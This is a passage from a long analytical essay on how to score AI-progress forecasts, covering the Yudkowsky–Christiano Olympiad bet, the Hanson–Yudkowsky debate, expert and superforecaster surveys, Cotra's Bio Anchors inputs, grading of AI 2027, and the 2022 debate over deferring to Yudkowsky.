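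Later forecasts do not belong in the same table. The Manifold price was 45% shortly before the 2025 contest and, according to the discussion of *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*, had earlier been around 85%. Those traders knew about the near miss of 2024, so they were answering an easier version of the question than Yudkowsky was in 2021. The Brier score of 0.30 for the 45% price therefore does not make them better forecasters than he was. A fair comparison would need the price on the day he wrote.

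The same discussion quotes Greg Burnham's forecast that AlphaProof had a 70% chance of gold in 2025. Both winning systems were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. Someone who remembers the forecast as "70% for an AI gold" will give him a Brier score of 0.09, but if AlphaProof did not win, the correct score for the forecast he made is 0.49.

### How many questions it takes

One bit is not much, and most questions of this kind yield less. Suppose that Yudkowsky's 16% is right for a whole series of questions on which Christiano says 8%. In 16% of them the event happens and Yudkowsky gains one bit. In the other 84% he loses 0.131 bits. His average gain is

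0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 ≈ 0.05 bits per question

Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. Reaching them at this rate takes about 87 independent questions. If Christiano's 8% is right instead, he gains about 0.04 bits per question and needs about 106 questions to reach the same odds.

Even 87 questions may not be enough, since that number only brings the average odds up to 20 to 1. Yudkowsky reaches those odds if at least 14 of the 87 events happen. If the true rate is 16%, this occurs slightly more than half the time. About one time in six, ten or fewer happen, and the evidence favors Christiano even though Yudkowsky is right.

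Larger disagreements take far fewer questions to settle. If one person says 75%, the other says 25%, and 75% is the right probability, each question gives the first person an average advantage of about 0.79 bits, so six questions provide as much evidence as 87 with the smaller disagreement. Yudkowsky expected it to be very hard to find anything in the next five years on which he and Christiano disagreed that much. He was probably right, and if so, only a long list of small disagreements could have produced a convincing score.

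The questions also need to be independent and fairly chosen. Four consecutive Olympiads would not make four independent questions, because one advance in machine reasoning could be enough to win all the later ones. Adverse selection may also have affected this question, since Christiano thought Yudkowsky had picked the one of Christiano's forecasts that he disagreed with most. A score based on forecasts that an opponent chose to challenge will tend to make people look like worse forecasters than they are.

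### Putting numbers on the 2008 debate

Scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky with invented probabilities is worth doing once, to see how much the choice of probabilities affects the result. The 2023 review of their debate named a winner on five claims: the value of Cyc, whether AI or brain emulations would come first, the sharing of learned content, the spread of improvements, and algorithms versus computing power. If each man gave 80% to the outcome he expected and 20% to the one his rival expected, each claim favors its winner by a factor of four.

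In the review, Yudkowsky won the claims about Cyc and emulations, and Hanson won the other three. The odds are therefore 4³ to 4², or four to one, in Hanson's favour. Several readers disputed the verdict on shared content. If they are right, Yudkowsky wins three claims to Hanson's two, and the odds become four to one in his favour, a sixteenfold change.

| Treatment of the five claims | Result |
|---|---|
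| The review's verdicts, 80% against 20% | Hanson, 4 to 1 |
| Shared content goes to Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky, 4 to 1 |
| The two sharing claims count as one | Even |
| 60% against 40% on every claim | Hanson, 1.5 to 1 |
| Hanson gives emulations first only 55% | Hanson, 9 to 1 |
| 95% against 5% on Cyc | Yudkowsky, 1.2 to 1 |

If one side gives each of five independent claims 80% and the other gives it 20%, the closest possible result is four to one, because one side must win at least three claims. A score of four to one here therefore means only that the debate was as close as the method allows. At 60% against 40%, the same verdicts give 1.5 to one. Using the same probabilities for every claim also doesn't match the text. Hanson called emulations only slightly more likely than AI to come first, so he should lose much less than a factor of four for being wrong. He was far more definite about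 Cyc, and assuming 95% against 5% on that claim puts Yudkowsky ahead.

A reader who is unsure who won a claim can split the credit between the two men, as Christiano's rule for doubtful grading at the Olympiad suggests. If the reader is 60% confident that Hanson won on shared content, Hanson gets 60% of the two bits he would have gained by winning, minus 40% of the two he would have lost by losing, which leaves him 0.4 bits ahead on that claim. The other four claims cancel out, so Hanson leads overall by about 1.3 to 1.

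**Correlation.** Hanson's two claims about sharing both depended on AI designs becoming more alike, which they did. Counting the claims as two separate successes would therefore credit him twice for much the same insight, though counting them as one would overcorrect somewhat. Suppose that, on learning that AI systems can share content, a reader of Yudkowsky would have raised the probability that improvements also spread from 20% to 60%, and a reader of Hanson would have raised it from 80% to 90%. The spread of improvements then favors Hanson by a factor of 90/60, or 1.5, instead of 4, and his overall lead falls to 1.5 to one.

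The same care applies to claims that favour Yudkowsky. Hanson's prediction that AI would use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing failed, and a scorer could add it as a sixth claim. Taken at face value, it would bring the original ratio of four to one back to even. It should count for much less than another factor of four, though, because a reader who already knows that Cyc was a dead end would hardly expect the prediction to succeed.

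## What the numerical forecasts of 2016 to 2026 show

It takes dozens of questions to distinguish two forecasters who differ as little as Christiano and Yudkowsky did on the Olympiad. Between 2016 and 2026, AI researchers, superforecasters and volunteers forecast dates or numbers for far more questions than that, and enough time has passed to grade many of their answers. Some models of AI progress can be ranked by these grades, while others are tied.

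### Expert surveys and the date of grading

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked leading machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a high-school history essay. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the median answers of the 352 who replied with what AI had done by 2023. He found the grading "hard and subjective", and three judges ruled on whether AI had met the descriptions. Six milestones had come earlier than the median expert expected, and six had come later or were overdue. Only one, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, missed the experts' 90% interval. They had been 90% sure that AI would do this by then, and it had not.

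These experts look unbiased and fairly well calibrated. But Grace put the same questions to a similar group in the summer of 2022, and their forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones arrived before the new median dates and none arrived late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. The median expert did not expect AI to play championship poker until 2027, although a program had beaten a champion in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and met five milestones that the experts had placed four to ten years away.

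Alexander suspects that many experts were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable. If AI first manages a moderately hard task in 2022, an expert who always puts such tasks six years away will look accurate in the 2016 survey but wrong in the 2022 one. Over the six years between the surveys, the forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between keeping the same date and keeping the same number of years ahead. Question wording also made a large difference. When Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2061, but when she asked the same about every occupation, it was 2138.

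The good result in 2023 depended on when Alexander graded the forecasts. About half of the milestones had median dates that had not yet passed, so AI could still reach them early but could not yet be late. One was proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal, which the experts surveyed in 2016 expected in 2066 and those surveyed in 2022 expected in 2037. AI was already settling open questions in 2026, so the 2016 forecast for that milestone was about forty years too late. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* cautions that accuracy on the survey's nearer questions may not predict accuracy on the later ones, as the theorem milestone illustrates.

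### Superforecasters and specialists

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The Forecasting Research Institute has graded the 38 with known outcomes. Superforecasters and specialists working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual superforecasters and specialists failed to beat simple rules that assume no change or extend the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, which favors such rules.

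The results differed on the AI questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to the scores that language models reached on three tests.

| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |

If the three results were independent, they would favour the specialists by about 17 to one, and adding the Olympiad would raise this to about 65 to one. But they are far from independent, because they all resulted from rapid improvement in language models. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the specialists by perhaps three to one. Even this advantage is not visible in the overall accuracy scores, since most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with language models.

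The groups also disagreed about the longer run. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while specialists gave 9%. In this tournament, the group that expected AGI later also made less accurate forecasts of near-term AI progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between individuals' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. This doesn't show that near-term scores are useless for comparing timelines, because a person's estimate of the risk also depends on many things besides the speed of AI progress, such as how governments would react.

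In a separate Metaculus tournament, which offered prize money, whether the forecasts looked biased depended on whether the questions were pooled. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on other measures such as computing power. Open Philanthropy, which published the same analysis, reports no evidence of bias across all the questions combined. A critic and a defender of the forecasters could therefore each cite a correct result.

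### Grading a model by its inputs

Grading Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast is more informative because she published the estimates behind it as well as the final date. She estimated the computation needed to train transformative AI using several "anchors", such as the computation done by a human brain. The amount available depends on how much companies spend, how much computation a dollar buys, and how efficiently algorithms use it. In her central estimate, enough would first be available in the 2050s.

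In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared these inputs with what had happened since. Alexander, who writes the blog, drew on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which used Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. Her forecast of algorithmic progress was far too low, at about 30% a year when the measured figure was about 200%. The yearly growth rates work out as follows:

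measured: 3.6 (computation) × 3.0 (algorithms) ≈ 10.7

forecast: 2.8 (computation) × 1.3 (algorithms) ≈ 3.6

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall. Much of the rest probably comes from longer training runs, which Cotra left out of the model. Over five years, growth at the measured rate gives about 230 times as much effective computation as growth at her rate.

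Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers could optimise directly for a narrow test but not for something nobody had built. Researchers later found that the measured rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

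Grading the inputs reveals much more than observing that the 2050s now look too late. The headline date is a single prediction, and nobody can give it a final score until AGI arrives. If it is wrong, the fault might lie in the anchors, the spending forecast, the hardware forecast, or the idea that computation drives progress. The inputs can be checked against new evidence every year, and checking them shows which part to repair. Two errors in opposite directions could also have produced a good date by luck, and only grading the inputs would have revealed them.

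Crox's repaired version gives 2030, but it repairs Tom Davidson's model, which had a median of 2043 and adds a feedback loop in which AI helps with its own development. If growth were constant, a gap that takes 33 years to close at Cotra's rate would take about 18 years at the measured rate, which would move her date from 2053 to roughly 2038. The same adjustment would move Davidson's date to about 2032. These figures are rough because neither model has constant growth, but they suggest that the match with today's forecasts also depends on Davidson's feedback loop.

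The measured rates also bear on the old argument about algorithms and hardware. At these rates, algorithms account for about 46% of the growth in effective computation, compared with about 30% in the image-recognition figures that commenters used when scoring Hanson and Yudkowsky. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that algorithms matter a lot. The growth in spending and hardware counts in favor of the compute-based forecasters, who predicted it.

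Even the measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model's abilities fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, including the effect of improvements made after the main training. Cotra's figure was too low by any of these estimates, but the size of her error depends on which one a grader uses.

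*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that a forecast should be scored only on its final accuracy, not on its parts, and that Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's report was right while the report was wrong. One of Cotra's anchors was the computation done by all animals during evolution, which comes almost entirely from nematode worms. The post sees this as a sign that the method had lost contact with reality, and argues that averaging a bad estimate with better ones only hides the problem. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out and that removing them barely changes the predicted date.

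Yudkowsky had also expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. The post counts models that use more computation while answering as such a paradigm, but Alexander thinks the change was too small. A commenter agreed, arguing that using ever more computation on each answer soon costs more than hiring a person. Both sides accept that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI well before 2050.

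A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raised a more damaging objection, suggesting that social pressure may have determined in advance which date was acceptable. If Cotra had started with faster algorithmic progress, she might have changed something else to keep the answer respectable. Alexander replied that she had used the only suitable study available and had little room to adjust. The commenter pointed out that when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she made about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so there had been other ways to reach an earlier date.

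Nobody can rule this out from the report. But whatever the author's motives were, a reader can replace any input in a published model and see how the result changes, which isn't possible with an argument in prose. Grading the inputs also leaves the anchors mostly untested. Alexander's impression, which is not based on measurement, is that they fit how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go.

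The headline forecast will still be scored separately. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median. If AGI arrives around 2030, a rival who gave such timelines a 50% chance will have assigned the outcome more than five times the probability she did. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn had argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for inputs like algorithmic progress.

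### Short and longer timelines, scored on the same year

The AI 2025 survey is the most direct test of whether near-term accuracy shows who has the better long-run model. AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, recruited 421 people, mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI. They answered 11 questions about what would happen by the end of 2025 and also said when they expected human-level AI, defined as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was responsible for deciding the outcomes, and Epoch AI analysed the results.

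| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research engineering (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
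| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The other four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. OpenAI raised the level in three categories, for which the median forecasts had been 65%, 60% and 30%, and abolished the fourth category. The forecasters' ranges were reasonable for most benchmarks but too narrow for revenue. Their 80% intervals contained the true score on SWE-Bench Verified 87% of the time, but the true revenue only 58% of the time.

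Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. Their mean score on the five benchmarks was −0.014. Those who expected it later did slightly better, with a mean of +0.059. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 39% of the time. The real difference could plausibly be anything from 0.09 in favour of the short-timeline group to 0.24 in favour of the other.

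One year of accurate forecasts is weak evidence for a forecaster's date for human-level AI. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that the respondents' median date was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which would "naively" put the world on track for 2030. But the people who expected human-level AI later were just as accurate, so the same reasoning would also put the world on track for their dates.

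Epoch AI found that people with short timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, for instance on FrontierMath. However, the differences between the groups were small compared with the uncertainty. Suppose one group expected 45% on FrontierMath and the other 35%, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 15 points. The actual score of 40.7% would then favour the first group by only 1.03 to one. A score of 70% would have favoured it by 3.8 to one, so the test could have been informative if the 2025 results had been more surprising.

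People who agree about benchmarks can also disagree about what follows from them. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree largely about how well benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. Tidy tests that give quick feedback and involve one task at a time may be weak evidence of an AI's ability to do research on a codebase with millions of lines. If so, even perfect forecasts of test scores would not narrow their disagreement.

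The finding applies mainly to the comparison between short and medium timelines. Ninety per cent of respondents expected human-level AI by 2040, so most of the later group were thinking of the 2030s, and the survey barely tested the view that human-level AI will take until 2060. All 421 respondents also forecast the same five scores for the same year. Adding more respondents would measure accuracy in 2025 more precisely, but it would not show how the groups would have done in a different year.

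### Grading a scenario by its pace

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. They grade the scenario by comparing its pace with that of real progress. A score of 1 means that real progress matches the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

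AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and says that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined 15 numerical predictions, seven of which concern computing power. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. The graders preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power would not dominate, and this gave 58–66%. Their stated reason is good, but they were grading their own work.

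The score for AI 2027's coding prediction depends heavily on which version of the forecast is used. The prediction concerned METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. By the end of 2025, the horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of AI 2027's April 2025 forecasting model. But the graph originally shared contained an error and showed a steeper curve, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that curve.

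The ratio of 0.66 is the right score for the published prediction, because a reader who relied on the graph in April 2025 would have expected too much. The ratio of 1.04 is a better guide to whether the underlying model works, but it deserves a little less trust because the forecasters picked out the relevant run after finding the mistake.

AI's effect on the speed of software research, which the authors call uplift, scored a pace of 17%. One of them explained on Second Thoughts that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of what uplift had been at the start of 2025. The AI Futures Project replied on its blog that this revision arguably made the score unfairly harsh, since uplift had grown considerably during the year, but from a lower level than it had believed.

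*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the estimate of the overall pace had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. The update also leaves out some old predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. One of these had clearly failed, since the scenario had SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by then and the best model reached 74.5%. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the change of list. The update does include new misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and public concern about AI had not risen, at least as measured by the chosen poll.

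Kokotajlo uses the pace to adjust his dates. At 75% of the scenario's speed, AI companies would reach an "automated coder" in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo gives this method little weight, and it moved his latest forecast by one month. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that other evidence had already brought his median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

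The calculation assumes that the rest of the story will unfold in the same order, only later. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the question on general AI that Metaculus still uses, does not assume this. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as expecting *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029, though he does not expect American economic growth to exceed 15% in any year up to then. His model and Kokotajlo's therefore agree on much of what graders can check so far but disagree about what happens afterwards, so a high pace score supports both.

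Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, and reviewed it with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He correctly predicted the chatbot boom of 2023, a shift from making models bigger to letting them work for longer, and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. He expected far more AI propaganda than anyone has observed, and expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. He also expected developers to create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used coding, mathematics and web research.

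The scenario gave few probabilities, and its review took place in an interview, which is a friendly setting. But it was detailed and written before ChatGPT, and a reader who trusted it would have been less surprised by the next five years than one who trusted the 2022 expert survey.

### Whether persistent underestimation would separate the models

One year's result may separate two models only slightly, but repeated errors in the same direction add up. Suppose a slow model gives a 50% chance that progress in any year will exceed a certain level, and a faster model gives 80%. If progress exceeds that level five years in a row, and the years are independent, the evidence favours the faster model by 0.8⁵ to 0.5⁵, or about 10 to one.

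The calculation requires the slow model to stay the same. Forecasters who raise their estimates after every surprise may make good forecasts each year even though their original model fails. A grader should score the original model's predictions separately from the forecasters' revised ones.

There is evidence that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. The 2022 tournament and the 2022 expert survey both showed this, and Piper, in *Language models surprised us*, concludes that progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised machine-learning researchers, superforecasters and most other people. More recently, the median respondent to the AI 2025 survey expected revenue to be about half the actual figure. An outdated starting figure caused some of the error, but the companies' revenue also grew about 4.8-fold in a year, while many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple.

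Cotra took the AI 2025 survey in December 2024 and finished third. She later wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She predicted that AI would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on software tasks at the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours.

Within a few weeks, that forecast looked too low. The best model had a horizon of about five hours in January, and its successor reached about 12 hours in February. The February measurement was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks long enough to test the best models. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) gives her new guess of over 100 hours by the end of the year. It may never be possible to score her original forecast exactly, but she had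 clearly expected slower progress.

Her ten forecasts about particular tasks have so far been more accurate than that episode suggests. She gave five tasks an 80% chance of being done by December and five a 20% chance, which implied that AI would do about four of the first group and one of the second. In August, with help from two AI models, she judged in Planned Obsolescence that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. AI had clearly done two tasks in the first group. It had beaten a Pokémon game at about a ten-year-old's pace and solved every problem in the 2026 Olympiad. It had probably also made a passable visual novel, a simple story game. In the second group, it had arguably done one, the mathematics task. The August count was therefore already close to her forecast for the whole year.

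She also did not automatically raise her estimates for extreme outcomes. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, which several other forecasters thought was too high. By March the figure seemed about right to her again, as a large near-term surprise had changed her confidence in it more than the figure itself.

Other people have regularly expected too much of AI. *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates a dozen public predictions about 2025, most of which overestimated what AI would do. The author notes that people who publish striking near-term predictions tend to expect impressive results. The sceptic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks.

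The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, has the longest series of predictions. It makes about ten each year and grades its own predictions a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Only two of the ten predictions made in 2025 were full hits. Up to the 2024 report, the predictions were most accurate on what companies would build and least accurate on investment and geopolitics.

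Their misses were often right about the direction but too early. In 2023, for example, they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, which happened, but took longer. They reasonably point out that most of their predictions concerned unlikely events, but without stated probabilities, nobody can tell whether getting 48% right is good. No rival answered the same questions, so readers also can't use the series to judge whose model is better.

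| Forecasts | Who judged them | Main error about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Expert survey, 2016 | Alexander, with three judges | None overall by 2023; far too slow on mathematics by 2026 |
| Expert survey, 2022 | Alexander, with three judges | Too slow |
| Risk tournament, 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute | Too slow, especially superforecasters |
| AI 2025 survey | Lifland | Close on most benchmarks; too low on revenue |
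| *AI 2027* | Its authors | Too fast |
| Cotra's forecasts for 2026 | Cotra, with AI help | Too slow on software; mixed on other tasks |
| State of AI Report | Its authors | Often too early |

The direction of the error depends largely on who made the forecast. People who expected slow progress in 2022 underestimated it, while *AI 2027*, which described a very fast scenario, somewhat overestimated it. Most respondents to the AI 2025 survey held views between these two, and their benchmark forecasts were close to the actual results.

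Persistent underestimation of AI progress is therefore good evidence against models like that of the 2022 superforecasters, who gave a 1% chance to AGI by 2030 and less than 10%, on average, to the AI progress that followed. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between a model that predicts human-level AI in 2030 and one that predicts it in 2038, because people who held those views made similar forecasts for 2025 and got similar scores.

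Lifland and Erdil disagree about whether high test scores lead to automated research, so forecasts of how much AI speeds up research would test their models more directly than forecasts of scores on another mathematics benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute is already collecting repeated forecasts from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a plan to identify the most accurate members and examine their other beliefs. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament will have answers in 2030, when its participants' forecasts will have had eight years to diverge.

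## How much weight a past record should carry now

Readers who have to act before 2030 must rely on existing records. A good record might persuade a reader to adopt a person's probabilities, to take seriously the ideas that person thinks important, or to believe one of the person's models. A record that supports one of these may give little support to the others. Rob Bensinger, defending Yudkowsky in 2022, brought up Linus Pauling, who made great discoveries in chemistry but also argued badly for enormous doses of vitamin C. Readers who rightly studied Pauling's ideas about molecules would have been wrong to share his confidence about vitamins.

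Conversely, someone who gives every supposed technological revolution a 2% chance may be well calibrated but no help to an investor deciding which one to study.

### The 2022 argument over deference

Deference means moving one's belief toward another person's because of who holds it. Garfinkel wrote most of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* after Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity", which treated human extinction from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) as virtually certain. Garfinkel's own estimate for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2100 was a few per cent. He thought the essay contained no substantial new arguments, so its large effect on readers suggested that many were responding to Yudkowsky's authority.

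Garfinkel saw two good reasons to give Yudkowsky's views extra weight. Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else, and he and Nick Bostrom had done the most to develop the arguments. But Garfinkel also thought Yudkowsky had a mixed track record and tended to make dramatic, overconfident predictions. Garfinkel concluded that people should defer to Yudkowsky's risk estimates no more than to those of anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject.

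He later conceded that he had not shown that these considerations cancel out, and called the post's central thesis under-supported. But he still denied that inventing an idea makes someone the best judge of it. The first person to take the COVID-19 lab-leak theory seriously, he pointed out, is not necessarily the most reliable judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some are early only because they became confident before the evidence justified it. Other things being equal, though, he would defer somewhat more to a pioneer.

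Richard Ngo, the commenter who saw a mixed record as an unavoidable part of breaking new ground, agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and he rated Yudkowsky above almost anyone on that. As evidence, he cited the effective altruism community, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and which had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over a decade. This evidence is weakened by the fact that Yudkowsky's own writing did much to move that community.

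Ngo's better point was that some people state what their own reasoning implies, while others first adjust for what everyone else thinks. Those who adjust look better calibrated, but if everyone defers to people who are themselves deferring, nobody adds new information. Ngo therefore advised correcting Yudkowsky's views for overconfidence and then giving the corrected worldview, as a whole, substantial weight.

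Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that people who have to make decisions now need the actual probabilities. For example, a funder might be considering whether to move nearly all its biosecurity money to AI. Preventing extinction by a pandemic saves humanity's future only if AI does not destroy it. Shah took Yudkowsky's probability of doom from AI to be 99.99%, a figure he had heard second-hand. At that probability, the pandemic work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mattering. Shah's own figure for doom was below 50%, which gives the work a better than even chance of mattering. The two estimates of the work's value differ by a factor of at least 5,000.

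Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's considered probability was about 95%, because the higher figure assumed that no "miracles" would occur. At 95%, the pandemic work would matter in one world out of 20, and the gap would shrink to a factor of about ten.

**Ngo's calculation.** Ngo answered with a different case from Shah's list, a hypothetical organisation devoted to solving Yudkowsky's health problems. He assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are true, and supposed that Yudkowsky gives them 90% and Ngo 10%. A donor who simply adopted one man's number or the other's would see a ninefold difference. Suppose instead that the donor halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, gives the result 30% of the weight, and gives the other 70% to researchers who agree with Ngo:

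0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

A donor who gave Yudkowsky no special weight would use about 0.1. Deferring to him therefore roughly doubles the organisation's apparent value, a difference Ngo thought was small compared with the other uncertainties in funding AI safety.

Shah called this a crazy way to compare costs and benefits. By the same reasoning, two people who gave advocates of deworming programmes a 70% and a 50% chance of being right could disagree about the programmes' value by at most a factor of 1.4. Shah wanted to compare actions with each other and include how much each would achieve.

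Shah is right that Ngo's sum leaves out the size of the benefit. But partial deference also shrinks the gap in Shah's own example. If a funder gives 30% of the weight to Yudkowsky's 99.99% and 70% to an estimate of 50%, the chance that AI spares humanity is

0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.35

Pandemic work then loses about 30% of its value instead of nearly all. In this example, probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude change the decision by orders of magnitude only for readers who give almost all their weight to one person's estimate. Garfinkel was worried about such readers, especially newcomers who knew little about the range of opinion.

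How a reader corrects for overconfidence also matters. Halving a probability turns 90% into 45% and 99.99% into 50%, which gives two very different claims almost the same result. Taking the square root of the odds turns nine to one into three to one, or 75%, and 9,999 to one into about 100 to one, or 99%. Someone who fully adopted Yudkowsky's corrected figure would give humanity a 50% chance of survival by the first method and a 1% chance by the second. Yudkowsky doesn't have the long record of stated probabilities needed to show which correction suits him.

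Ngo's deeper objection was to combining opinions one question at a time instead of treating each worldview as a whole. He later gave the example of a student thinking of applying to MIT. One adviser expects the student to get in and regret it, and another expects a rejection but thinks the student would be happy there. Suppose the first adviser puts the chance of admission at 90% and the chance of being happy there, if admitted, at 10%, and the second gives 10% and 90%. Each then implies a 9% chance that the student gets in and is happy. Averaging their answers to each question gives 50% for both, which implies a 25% chance, though both advisers put it at 9%.

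Ngo would rather work out which actions follow from each worldview and give each one the most influence over the decisions that matter most under it. On this approach, a record of predictions matters as evidence of how good someone's advice is. Ngo imagined a version of Kurzweil who foresaw the importance of computing power but thought individuals were powerless to affect the future. That person's forecasts would deserve attention, but he might have no idea which plans make any difference.

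Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer, but pointed out that somebody still has to set the shares. Garfinkel's post was about those shares, and cutting a worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of all resources. Shah also doubted that anyone could grade past advice well, since people state far more beliefs than recommendations.

In the 2025 essay *The problem of graceful deference*, TsviBT calls Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on extinction risk from AI but regrets how far people followed him. TsviBT thinks they put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading everyone not to build AGI. In the comments, Wei Dai disagreed with the praise. He thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background but poor at choosing a direction, for example in believing that a small team could win the race to AI while also taking the trouble to make it safe.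 TsviBT suggested that people should at least say when they are deferring, so that listeners don't mistake one person's opinion for a consensus.

Neither Garfinkel nor Ngo would have adopted Yudkowsky's probabilities as stated, so they disagreed about them less than their tone suggested. Ngo put his credence in Yudkowsky's worldview at 15 or 20%. Yudkowsky's record supports both reading his ideas closely, as Ngo argued, and distrusting his numbers, as Garfinkel did. Wei Dai's list is a reason not to assume that someone with good ideas also has good plans.

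### Whether past accuracy lasts

Deferring to people because of their records makes sense only if accuracy persists. The best evidence that it does comes from the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's team in the IARPA tournament. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made over two years about 199 events, and found that past performance predicted future performance. The top 2% of forecasters stayed ahead for three years running, which *Individual foresight* (Schuler, Murmann and colleagues, 2025) takes as a sign of stable ability.

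*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) collects 89 correlations between forecasting accuracy and its possible predictors. A correlation of 1 means that one measure predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all. The table gives the correlations for past accuracy. "Discrimination" means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

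| What the researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two random halves of a person's questions, about 21 in each | 0.75 |
| Accuracy ranking in one season and the next | 0.37 and 0.44 |
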